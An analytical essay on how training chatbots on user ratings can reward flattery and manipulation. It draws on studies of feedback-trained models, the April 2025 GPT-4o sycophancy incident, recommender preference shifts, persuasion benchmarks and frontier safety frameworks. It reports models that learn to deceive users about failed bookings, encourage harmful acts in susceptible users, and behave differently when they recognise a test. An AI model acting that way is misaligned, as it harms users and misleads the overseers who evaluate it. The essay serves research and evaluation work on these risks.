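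Many training methods have no fixed cut-off. Instead, they count each session at γ times the value of the one before, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If use continues indefinitely, flattery wins when its later gains outweigh its early losses:

0.1 × (γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵ + …) > 0.1 × (1 + γ + γ²)

This simplifies to γ³ > ½, or γ above about 0.79. We can read γ as the chance that a user comes back after each session. Flattery then earns more in total if at least about 80% of users return each time. That threshold would be lower if flattery also made people more likely to return.

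The result depends on the assumption that ratings for flattery rise with use. If the ratings instead started at 0.8 and fell to 0.6 as users tired of it, a short horizon would favour flattery and a long one would favour plain answers. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found the warm AI less engaging over time, which is some evidence that users do tire of it. But they also became sadder about losing access to it, so a system rewarded for ratings might learn different behaviour from one rewarded for keeping people subscribed.

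### Long horizons that nobody chose

Training only on ratings of single sessions doesn't always avoid the problem. Suppose a company pools the ratings from users who each had ten sessions with one of the two styles. Flattery averages (3 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.8) ÷ 10 = 0.74 per session, compared with 0.70 for plain answers. Training still favours flattery, even though it doesn't add up ratings across sessions, because most of the ratings for flattery come from people who already rely on it.

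Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found a similar effect in a simple game. In each round, a learning program could cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in that round and raised it by a full point in the next. The researchers set γ, the weight given to future rewards, to zero, so the program should have ignored the next round and defected. One common learning method, Q-learning, still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. A program that cooperates in one round has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperating tends to coincide with a good score, even though it lowers the score for that round.

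The way developers choose between versions of a system can also introduce a long horizon. In another experiment, Krueger and colleagues trained many short-sighted programs side by side and, at intervals, replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Programs that happened to cooperate had done better by the time of the comparison, so selection spread cooperation, which each program's own training was meant to discourage. This happened often in large groups and almost never without the selection step.

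A chatbot company could accidentally do much the same thing if it trained each version on single-session ratings, ran several versions for a month, and kept the one that retained the most users. The monthly choice would favor any influence on users that takes weeks to increase retention. I don't know how strong this effect would be with a handful of versions, since Krueger and colleagues saw it most clearly with large groups of systems and frequent selection.

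Selection can also raise scores by changing who the users are. Suppose half of a chatbot's users rate it 0.9 and half rate it 0.5, for an average of 0.7. If half of the dissatisfied users leave, the average rises to 0.77, although nobody is happier. Krueger and colleagues built a simulated news service in which recommendations could change both what readers liked and which readers stayed. Adding the selection step made the recommender more accurate sooner, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster.

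They tried to prevent this by rotating the programs between copies of the environment, so no program could benefit from its own earlier investment. The rotation worked in the simple game but not in the news service. With chatbots, the equivalent would be regularly moving users between differently trained models, which would be awkward for a product that people value partly because it remembers them.

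### A chatbot trained on simulated users

Williams and colleagues showed in an early study that training a language model on user feedback can make it manipulative. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. A second language model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as having received a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth a thumbs-down, then trained the model on both groups. They used the new version for the next round.

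The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), suits this kind of data because it learns from separate good and bad examples. Other methods need someone to choose between two replies to the same message, which ordinary users rarely do.

The conversations covered four situations:

| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat with someone tempted by, for example, drugs or theft | Support for giving in to the temptation | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
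| Booking a flight, hotel, meal or event when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To lie that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on whether to try something risky, such as gambling | Having tried it, because the simulation made it a good experience | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Questions about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

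The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked whether she could take medicine from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and told her how to keep anyone from noticing the missing stock. Similar behaviour emerged when the researchers trained Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model.

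### Targeting a susceptible minority

In those runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would mark down a chatbot that encouraged them to drink. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users. The "gameable" users rewarded harmful replies, and the others rewarded sound advice. Each conversation began with a description of the user, and the descriptions of gameable users suggested they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot.

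Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them in their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Some invented ratings show why this pays. Suppose gameable users rate harmful encouragement at 0.9 and good advice at 0.5, while the others rate them at 0.1 and 0.7:

| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.7 = 0.696 |
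| Encourages everyone | 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.116 |
| Encourages only gameable users | 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.7 = 0.704 |

Targeting gameable users produces the highest average rating, but the gain is less than a hundredth of a point, so a company that watched only its average would hardly notice. The difference can still affect training, which uses individual conversations. If a company trained on the top-rated sixteenth of all conversations, and the harmful ones with gameable users all ranked at the top, 2% of conversations would supply 32% of the positive examples.

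The model also has to distinguish gameable users from others. With these ratings, encouraging a gameable user gains 0.4 and encouraging anyone else loses 0.6, so encouragement raises the average rating only when the chance that the user is gameable is above 60%. If 2% of users are gameable, the model would need a clue about 74 times as common among them as among other users to reach that threshold.

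A single message may rarely contain clues that strong, but a model can also use clues that are unrelated to gullibility. In one version of the experiment, half the users were gameable, and the descriptions differed only in the user's favourite colour. The model learned to behave harmfully with the gameable users, who liked red, even faster than it had with those described as gullible. In another version, both kinds of user opened with the same message, so the model had to infer from the rest of the conversation which kind it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and, by mistake, in 20% of those with the others.

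Training on ratings from users is riskier than training on ratings from paid evaluators in one respect. A model normally has no information about the evaluator who will score its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most evaluators share. A deployed chatbot may have months of notes about the user who rates its replies, and could use them to exploit that user's particular weaknesses.

### Safeguards that failed

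Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the behaviour. Mixing in ordinary safety training data made little difference, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, check each conversation and remove the harmful ones from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from learning to lie about successful bookings, but the model instead learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to detect.

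Standard public tests of sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the problem. The models often scored about the same after training as before. When 2% of users were gameable, the scores did not differ at all, probably because the tests contained few of the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. Continued safety training improved the scores without making the therapy conversations much safer, so it could have given a developer false confidence.

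The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, even though its training had not involved written reasoning. A developer reading this might therefore think the model was well-meaning but mistaken. Written reasoning doesn't reliably reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so these passages can't establish whether the model was trying to manipulate anyone.

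### What simulated users can't show

The experiment shows that the process can happen when users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users would do so. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward such replies, and they acknowledge that parts of the set-up were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. They argue that the result matters as long as a small fraction of real users give similar feedback. That seems reasonable for therapy-style chats, since the targeting worked when only 2% of the simulated users were of this kind, but they didn't test smaller groups in the same detail.

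The simulated users also had no lives outside the conversation. A real customer whose flight was never booked will find out at the airport, and may complain or leave. A real smoker may have family who argue with the chatbot's advice. Such reactions could train a model not to deceive users, if the company links them to the conversation that caused them. If the complaint never reaches the training data, the model is still trained on the thumbs-up the user gave before discovering the lie.

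The experiment also does not confirm that longer horizons make manipulation worse. Its main conversations lasted one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues trained on conversations of up to ten turns, the harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, which they attributed to unstable training. The toy case gives a reason to expect that a better training method would exploit a longer horizon, but their data neither support nor rule this out.

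There is evidence from real people for parts of the process. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human ratings led models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues expect the effect to be at least as strong with users, because evaluators should be harder to game. I'm less sure, because users often know more about their own situation than an evaluator does and can check whether the code runs.

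Claude users gave high ratings to potentially disempowering conversations, so a company that trains directly on such ratings might reinforce the problem. Sharma and colleagues didn't test this by retraining a model on the ratings.

Williams and colleagues also observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. This is weak evidence, because companion apps may attract vulnerable people however companies train the chatbots. In De Freitas and colleagues' audit of how apps reply to farewells, Chai used manipulative replies least often of the five apps that used them, although its developer had published research on training chatbots for engagement.

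### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The company had added user ratings to the model's training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

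OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

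The update then went through several checks before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| A specific test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

OpenAI released the update because of the favourable numbers, despite the testers' doubts. Two days later, it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. It began withdrawing the update on Monday 28 April and finished about a day later. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before each release and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

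The trial with users couldn't provide an independent check. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use, and OpenAI had trained the model partly on the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to win approval by flattering people will score well on a test that measures approval. A useful check has to measure something that the training didn't reward, such as whether users' beliefs are accurate.

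The incident is stronger evidence than the simulation in one way, because the users, ratings and product were real. But it can't show how much the new reward signal contributed. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison with each change removed. It also didn't publish any measurements of how the update affected people's beliefs or decisions.

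OpenAI noticed the problem within days, partly because so many people could see it. A version that flattered only 2% of users would have affected about 10 million people, but I expect it would have taken much longer to discover because the other 98% would have seen nothing unusual.

OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help if people tire of flattery, but if they come to depend on it, as in the toy case, training on long-term satisfaction would reward flattery more than training on single ratings does. OpenAI would need to know which users tire of flattery and which come to depend on it before making this change.

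### Influence compared with what?

People's views shift over months even without a chatbot, so researchers who want to find out how a feedback-trained system changes its users need to decide what to compare those users with. Researchers who study recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or posts people see, have worked on this problem for longer.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe each user by a set of preferences that changes over time. Any rule for choosing what to show, called a policy, produces its own path of preferences. The influence of one policy relative to another is the difference between the two paths:

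influence at time t = preferences at t under policy A − preferences at t under policy B

Suppose a user rates a belief at 50 in January. By June, the rating would be 70 with a flattering chatbot, 62 with a plain one and 58 with none. The flattering chatbot's influence is 12 points relative to no chatbot and 8 points relative to the plain one. The 20-point change since January overstates its influence, because 8 of those points would have happened without a chatbot. A company deciding which version to release needs the comparison with the plain chatbot, while a government concerned about chatbots in general needs the comparison with no chatbot.

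A company can estimate the average difference between versions by assigning them at random, but only after exposing people to the risky one. Carroll and colleagues propose simulating how preferences would develop under a new policy before it is released. They do this with a model trained on records of what people saw and chose.

They also need a baseline that they consider reasonably safe. One candidate is the user's initial preferences, but this treats every change of mind as suspect. Another is what they call natural preference shifts, meaning the path the user would follow if the system recommended items at random. They then measure how far a policy departs from the baseline:

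distance = total over time of [value of the chosen items under the new preferences − value of the same items under the baseline preferences]

If people love what they are watching in June but wouldn't have wanted it without the recommender's influence, the distance is large.

In a simulation, Carroll and colleagues compared a recommender trained to maximise the next choice with one trained to maximise total engagement over time. They also trained a version of the long-horizon recommender with a penalty for moving users away from the two baselines. The table shows how much value users got from the items they chose, judged by three sets of preferences.

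| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long horizon raised engagement by 31%, but the recommended items had about zero value by users' initial preferences and negative value by their natural preferences. The short-horizon recommender moved users in the same direction but less far, so a short horizon reduces this kind of influence without removing it. The penalty lowered engagement somewhat and kept users much closer to both baselines.

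Carroll and colleagues designed the simulated users so that a recommender would gain by shifting their preferences, so these numbers aren't estimates for a real service. The simulation is still a useful test of the prediction method, because the researchers knew the users' true preferences. When they trained the long-horizon recommender inside their predictive model, its predicted combined score on the three measures was 7.17, but its true score was 3.36. For the penalised version, the prediction was nearly right (15.15 against 15.52). The method ranked the two recommenders correctly but badly underestimated how far the more manipulative one had shifted users' preferences.

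The natural baseline for a recommender, showing random videos, is hard to carry over to chatbots because a chatbot that gave random replies would be useless. A plain assistant, an older version or no assistant could each serve as the baseline instead, and the choice should depend on the decision the comparison is meant to inform.

Distance from a baseline also measures influence in general, not just manipulation. A good tutor, for example, moves students far from where they would otherwise have been. Krueger and colleagues similarly argue that removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences is often better than giving it an incentive to preserve those preferences, since people should still be able to respond to good arguments.

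### Testing whether a system exploits its influence

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, compare the real policy with the one the same training process would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. The real policy exploits user tampering if it makes a different choice from the hypothetical one in any situation. Carroll and colleagues instead compare what happens to the users. Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, a system could therefore change people a great deal by accident without exploiting user tampering.

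In one study, a simulated news service recommended 30 articles per user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The system received a reward for every click. Drawing on studies of social media, the researchers programmed the simulated users to become more attached to their own side whenever they saw an article from the other.

With left-wing users, the recommender learned a three-stage strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on but which made them more partisan. It spent the second half collecting clicks on left-wing articles. It used the same strategy on right-wing users, with the left-wing and right-wing articles swapped, but not on centrists, because its recommendations couldn't polarise them.

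The arithmetic resembles the flattery case. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Showing seven right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones loses about 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 clicks. If this raised the chance of clicking on a left-wing article to 60% (an invented figure), the last 15 articles would get 15 × 0.2 = 3 extra clicks. Anyone who tested only the first half of the session would think the system was bad at predicting what people like.

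A simple policy that tried sources at random for ten articles and then stuck with the most popular one got about as many clicks as the polarising strategy. Yet training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy. This is worrying because it means manipulation doesn't have to get many more clicks than honest service for training to produce it. It also suggests that a company might be able to give up manipulation without losing many clicks. Both conclusions come from a deliberately simple simulation with five kinds of user, in which the researchers chose the size of the polarising effect.

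### What advertisers learned from long experiments

Online companies have already had to measure how a product changes its users over time. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied this at Google, where teams routinely compared two versions of a page in short experiments. They warn that the effect during an experiment doesn't always predict the effect after launch, once users have changed their behaviour in response. Their summary, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), describes their work on "ads blindness" and "sightedness", where people become less or more inclined to interact with ads depending on what they have seen before.

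Suppose a search engine shows 20% more ads, and the extra ones are slightly worse, so clicks per ad immediately fall by 5%. Total clicks rise by 14% (1.2 × 0.95 = 1.14), so the change looks good in a two-week test. Over the following year, users learn to ignore the ads and click on each one 20% less often. Total clicks are then 9% below where they started (1.14 × 0.8 = 0.91).

The blog post *Focus on the Long-term* (2022) describes the same pattern at Google, where showing more ads raised revenue at first and lowered it later. According to the post, Google halved advertising on mobile devices because of this work. This is a rare case in which a long measurement overturned the conclusion of short ones and changed a major product.

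Other platforms have run similar studies. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments designed to track how members' behaviour changes with the number of ads. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Collis) uses a nine-year experiment made possible by Facebook's holdout group, which shows that a company can keep a comparison group for much longer than any of the chatbot trials have lasted.

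For chatbots, a company could separate changes in the product from changes in the user in three steps:

1. Give one random group an agreeable version and another a plain version for three months.
2. Give both groups the plain version for two weeks.
3. Compare how the groups behave during those two weeks, and survey them about their beliefs.

Both groups now use the same chatbot, so any average difference must come from the effects of the earlier version. If the formerly flattered users ask for fewer second opinions or hold less accurate beliefs, three months of flattery have changed them. The company would have to switch off stored memories during the final two weeks, or the two groups wouldn't be using the same product. As with any long product test, it should also survey people who stopped using the chatbot.

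The advertising studies worked partly because users who disliked the ads eventually clicked less, which lost Google money and so aligned its interests with theirs. A manipulative chatbot may not lose its company money in this way. In the toy case, a year of ratings would favour flattery more clearly than a week would, because users who rely on the chatbot keep rating it highly. A longer experiment with the wrong measure would therefore make the company more confident in the wrong version.

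## Drawing conclusions about later and more capable models

A company that ran a year-long experiment on its chatbot would probably have replaced the model before the experiment ended. Even short studies go out of date quickly. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested four chatbots in August 2025, and by November they were running a second study because three of the four had successors. Anyone who uses such results to judge the next model has to make a further inference, from a tested model to an untested one.

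### From matching advertisements to beating debaters

Three results may exaggerate how quickly AI became more persuasive, because the opponent changed between the second and the third. In 2025, Chen and colleagues' first paper found that chatbots roughly matched campaign advertisements. The same group's March 2026 paper found that newer chatbots beat the advertisements. By June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had shown that AI could out-persuade champion debaters. Nobody had tested the 2025 chatbots against debaters, so those chatbots might have won too.

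The first study in the March paper recruited 12,988 people on Prolific. On college fees for undocumented immigrants, chatbots raised the share of people who supported lower fees by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage, a technical fault showed people a blank page instead of the advertisement. The researchers instead used an advertising effect of 9.7 points from their 2025 paper, which fell to 5.9 when they reweighted it to match the new participants. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, larger than either figure, but the result on college fees is more trustworthy because it comes from a single randomised experiment.

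In the 2025 paper, both sides had managed about 13 points on this issue, so the human side did about as well in both papers, while the newer chatbots did roughly 7 points better than the 2025 one. Newer models may be only part of the reason. The newer chatbots were also told simply to persuade, or to persuade with information, instead of building rapport, and they wrote a median of 614 words, more than twice as many as the 2025 chatbot.

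### An old model as a yardstick

xAI's Grok 4 took part in both of the 2026 paper's studies, which helps to separate changes in the models from changes in the experiment. In the second study, with 6,157 people, each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view, whereas in the first it had argued for the same side with everyone. Grok 4's effect on minimum wage views fell from 12.7 points to 10.7. If we assume that the new design affected every model equally, we can allow for it by looking at how far each model was ahead of Grok 4.

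| Models tested in August and November 2025 | Effect in August (pp) | Effect in November (pp) | Lead over Grok 4 in August | Lead over Grok 4 in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, then Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.9 | 16.7 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3 | 14.1 | 13.6 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4.1, then GPT-5 | 11.7 | 14.5 | −1.0 | 3.8 |

Gemini seems to have become slightly less persuasive on the raw figures, but measured against Grok 4, all three developers' newer models did better, by 1.5 to 4.8 points. This is some evidence of real gains, but each effect has a margin of error of more than two points, so no single row is enough to establish a gain.

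How persuasive a chatbot is can depend more on its prompt than on its model. Chen and colleagues gave half the chatbots the information prompt that had worked best in the Levers study. In the second study, that prompt cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17.4 to 20.3. GPT-5 went from being the most persuasive of the four models with the plain prompt to the least persuasive with the information prompt. A developer who tested GPT-5 with only the information prompt would have measured about half the effect it had with the plain one, and someone misusing a model can try as many prompts as they like.

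The researchers looked for an explanation in 4,790 conversations. Attitudes moved furthest when the chatbot urged people to do something, such as call their representative, and GPT-5 did this most with the plain prompt. Citing sources and numbers made no detectable difference. These are only correlations, and the chatbots may have called for action mainly when someone already seemed to agree.

Results also depend on the side a chatbot takes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved people by 26.2 points when it argued for these policies and by 11.8 when it argued against them. Different people heard each side, so the model may not be the cause of the difference. Still, someone comparing two generations of models tested on different issues could easily mistake a gap like this for progress.

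### What a trend in one-session effects can predict

Even a clear trend can't continue in a straight line, because responses can't go past the end of the scale. Suppose 40% of people support a policy, one chatbot multiplies the odds of support by 2.25, and each later version multiplies them by 2.25 again. Support rises to 60% with the first version, then to 77%, 88% and 94% with the next three. The gains of 20, 17, 11 and 6 points look like slowing progress, although each version multiplied the odds by the same factor.

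Making models bigger also brings diminishing returns, as Hackenburg and colleagues found in an earlier experiment with single written messages from 24 models. The Levers study found a gain of 1.6 points per tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, raising an effect from 10 points to 20 through computing power alone would take nearly two million times as much.

That calculation is a poor guide to what developers will achieve, because they also change how they train models. According to AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary of the Levers study, the two versions of GPT-4o that differed by 3.5 points came out only seven months apart. A forecast based on model size would have predicted no difference between them.

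One-session scores also can't reflect abilities that the model has no chance to use in the session. In ten minutes with one stranger, a model can't carry out a plan that takes months, such as waiting until a user loses his job before recommending an investment. It also can't run twenty accounts that befriend the same town councillor. Two models could get identical scores even if only one of them could do these things.

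The abilities needed for long-term manipulation may be growing faster than persuasion scores. Chen and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, that the length of tasks agents can complete doubled about every seven months over six years. METR's January 2026 figures show faster growth since 2024. The tasks are mostly software work, so these results don't show that an agent could manage a relationship with a person for months. But they are a reason not to assume that long-term manipulation will improve as slowly as ten-minute persuasion.

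### Models that recognise a test

A more capable model may also be better at working out that it is in a test. If it then behaves differently, the test will give the wrong propensity:

measured rate = g × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − g) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model uses manipulative tactics in 8% of ordinary conversations and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the test conversations, researchers will measure a rate of 4%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 90% of them, they will measure 0.8%. The new model will look five times safer, although it manipulates users just as often.

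Models are getting better at some of the skills they would need to hide manipulation during a test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes 11 challenges that test whether a model can work out facts about its own situation. In one, the model has to notice that a setting limits the length of its answers, and change it. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the 11. Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported that the newer model succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently, though its results on the others were uneven. Outside testers also found that Gemini 3 Pro was prone to strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. These findings don't establish that either model hid manipulation during a test.

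Some models write that they think they are being tested. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 9% across automated audits of the model's behaviour, and xAI acknowledges that the model could also suspect a test without saying so. The 9% is hard to interpret without knowing how often Grok expresses the same suspicion to real users.

A model that recognizes a test could also manipulate more than it would in real use, if it treats an obviously artificial conversation as a game and plays a manipulative character. In the DeepMind study, Gemini 3 Pro had a higher rate of manipulative cues with simulated participants than with real people. We would expect the opposite from a model that behaved well whenever it spotted a simulation, though the two sets of conversations also differed in other ways. Developers could check for this bias by running the same classifier on test conversations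 and on real ones that users had agreed to share.

A model is probably less able to recognize efficacy tests with human participants as tests, because it is talking to a real person. But if it identified the conversation as a likely test, it could still argue less well than it can.

### How developers use the tests

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model meets the threshold if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts "over the course of interactions", and severe harm can reasonably be expected to result. The *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 (Google DeepMind, 2026), keeps this wording and still calls the threshold exploratory.

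Google DeepMind ran a study with 610 people in the UK to see whether Gemini 3 Pro was close to the "alert threshold", which is meant to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. As in its larger study, some participants (189) read flip cards, while the other 421 talked to an explicitly steered chatbot. The chatbots beat the cards on most measures. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was not significantly more effective, and its results were not near the threshold.

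The lack of a significant difference between the two models is weak evidence that they were equally persuasive. Even with 421 people talking to each model, the difference in the share who changed their minds would have to be about 10 percentage points for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The gains in the Grok 4 comparison were all less than half that size. Other measures can also change when efficacy doesn't seem to. In tests by Kowal and colleagues, compliance with harmful requests changed between the same two Gemini models.

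Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and found a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 against the cards, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. If 30% of people who read the cards changed their minds, that ratio would mean about 61% of people who talked to the chatbot changed theirs.

The model card also explains how Google DeepMind applies a result to later models. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the critical level. This assumption holds if the gap between the two levels, which the company calls a "safety buffer", is larger than any improvement between tests. But capabilities can improve sharply. Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges set by Google DeepMind, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, which put it over the alert threshold for cyber attacks but not at the critical level.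 The buffer worked in that case because the test resembled the danger. For manipulation, the company measures the buffer with single conversations, although the threshold concerns influence over several interactions.

The framework allows Google DeepMind to test more often if progress speeds up, and to move an alert threshold after a model reaches it if the model still seems far from the critical level. Version 3.1 introduced a lower level of concern for some risks, but not for manipulation. At this lower level, the company must already assess and reduce the risk. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post from the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the lower levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

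xAI's test involves no people. Grok 4.20 played a game called MakeMeSay, in which one model has 15 turns to trick another into saying a secret word. It won 8% of games, down from 13% for Grok 4, and xAI concluded that its powers of persuasion pose no significant risk. Yet Grok 4, with its 13% score, changed people's views by more than 10 points in Chen and colleagues' experiments. A low score in this game is therefore no sign that a model can't persuade people.

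OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a tracked risk in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It limited the revised framework to severe risks that meet several conditions, including being measurable and causing harm that is either immediate or impossible to remedy. The company said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Those measures can reduce harm, but they don't show whether each new model is more persuasive than the last.

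### What regulators ask for

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess for their most capable models. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the code and the AI Act both define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Article 5 of the Act bans certain manipulative practices only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Researchers can't ethically cause such harm in an experiment, so developers have to infer the harm from small changes in people's ratings and donations.

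The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts, says that the use of AI for manipulation in the real world is documented but not yet widespread. It also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

### Early warning or false reassurance

Supporters of short tests can argue that developers need some evidence before release, and that a trial lasting months would delay every model or finish too late. Critics can reply that a pass will reassure people about dangers the test never examined. Some invented numbers show how both could be right. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new models would be dangerous in long use, and that a short test flags 40% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones:

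| Test result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance that a model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 45 | 47% |
| Passed | 60 | 855 | 7% |

A flag raises the chance of danger from 10% to 47%, which would justify delaying a release. A pass lowers it only to 7%.

Whether the test does more good than harm depends on what the company does after a model passes. Suppose monitoring would catch half of the dangerous models the company releases. Monitoring alone would catch 50 of the 100, and the test followed by monitoring would catch 70. But if the company treated a pass as a reason not to monitor, it would catch only the 40 that the test flagged, fewer than if it had never run the test.

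Developers could make the warning more sensitive with little extra effort by including one old model in every round, as Chen and colleagues did with Grok 4, and by trying several prompts on each new model. They could also repeat the test whenever they retrain a model without renaming it. None of this would reveal a skill that takes months to use, so developers should never cancel a longer trial because a model passed the short test.
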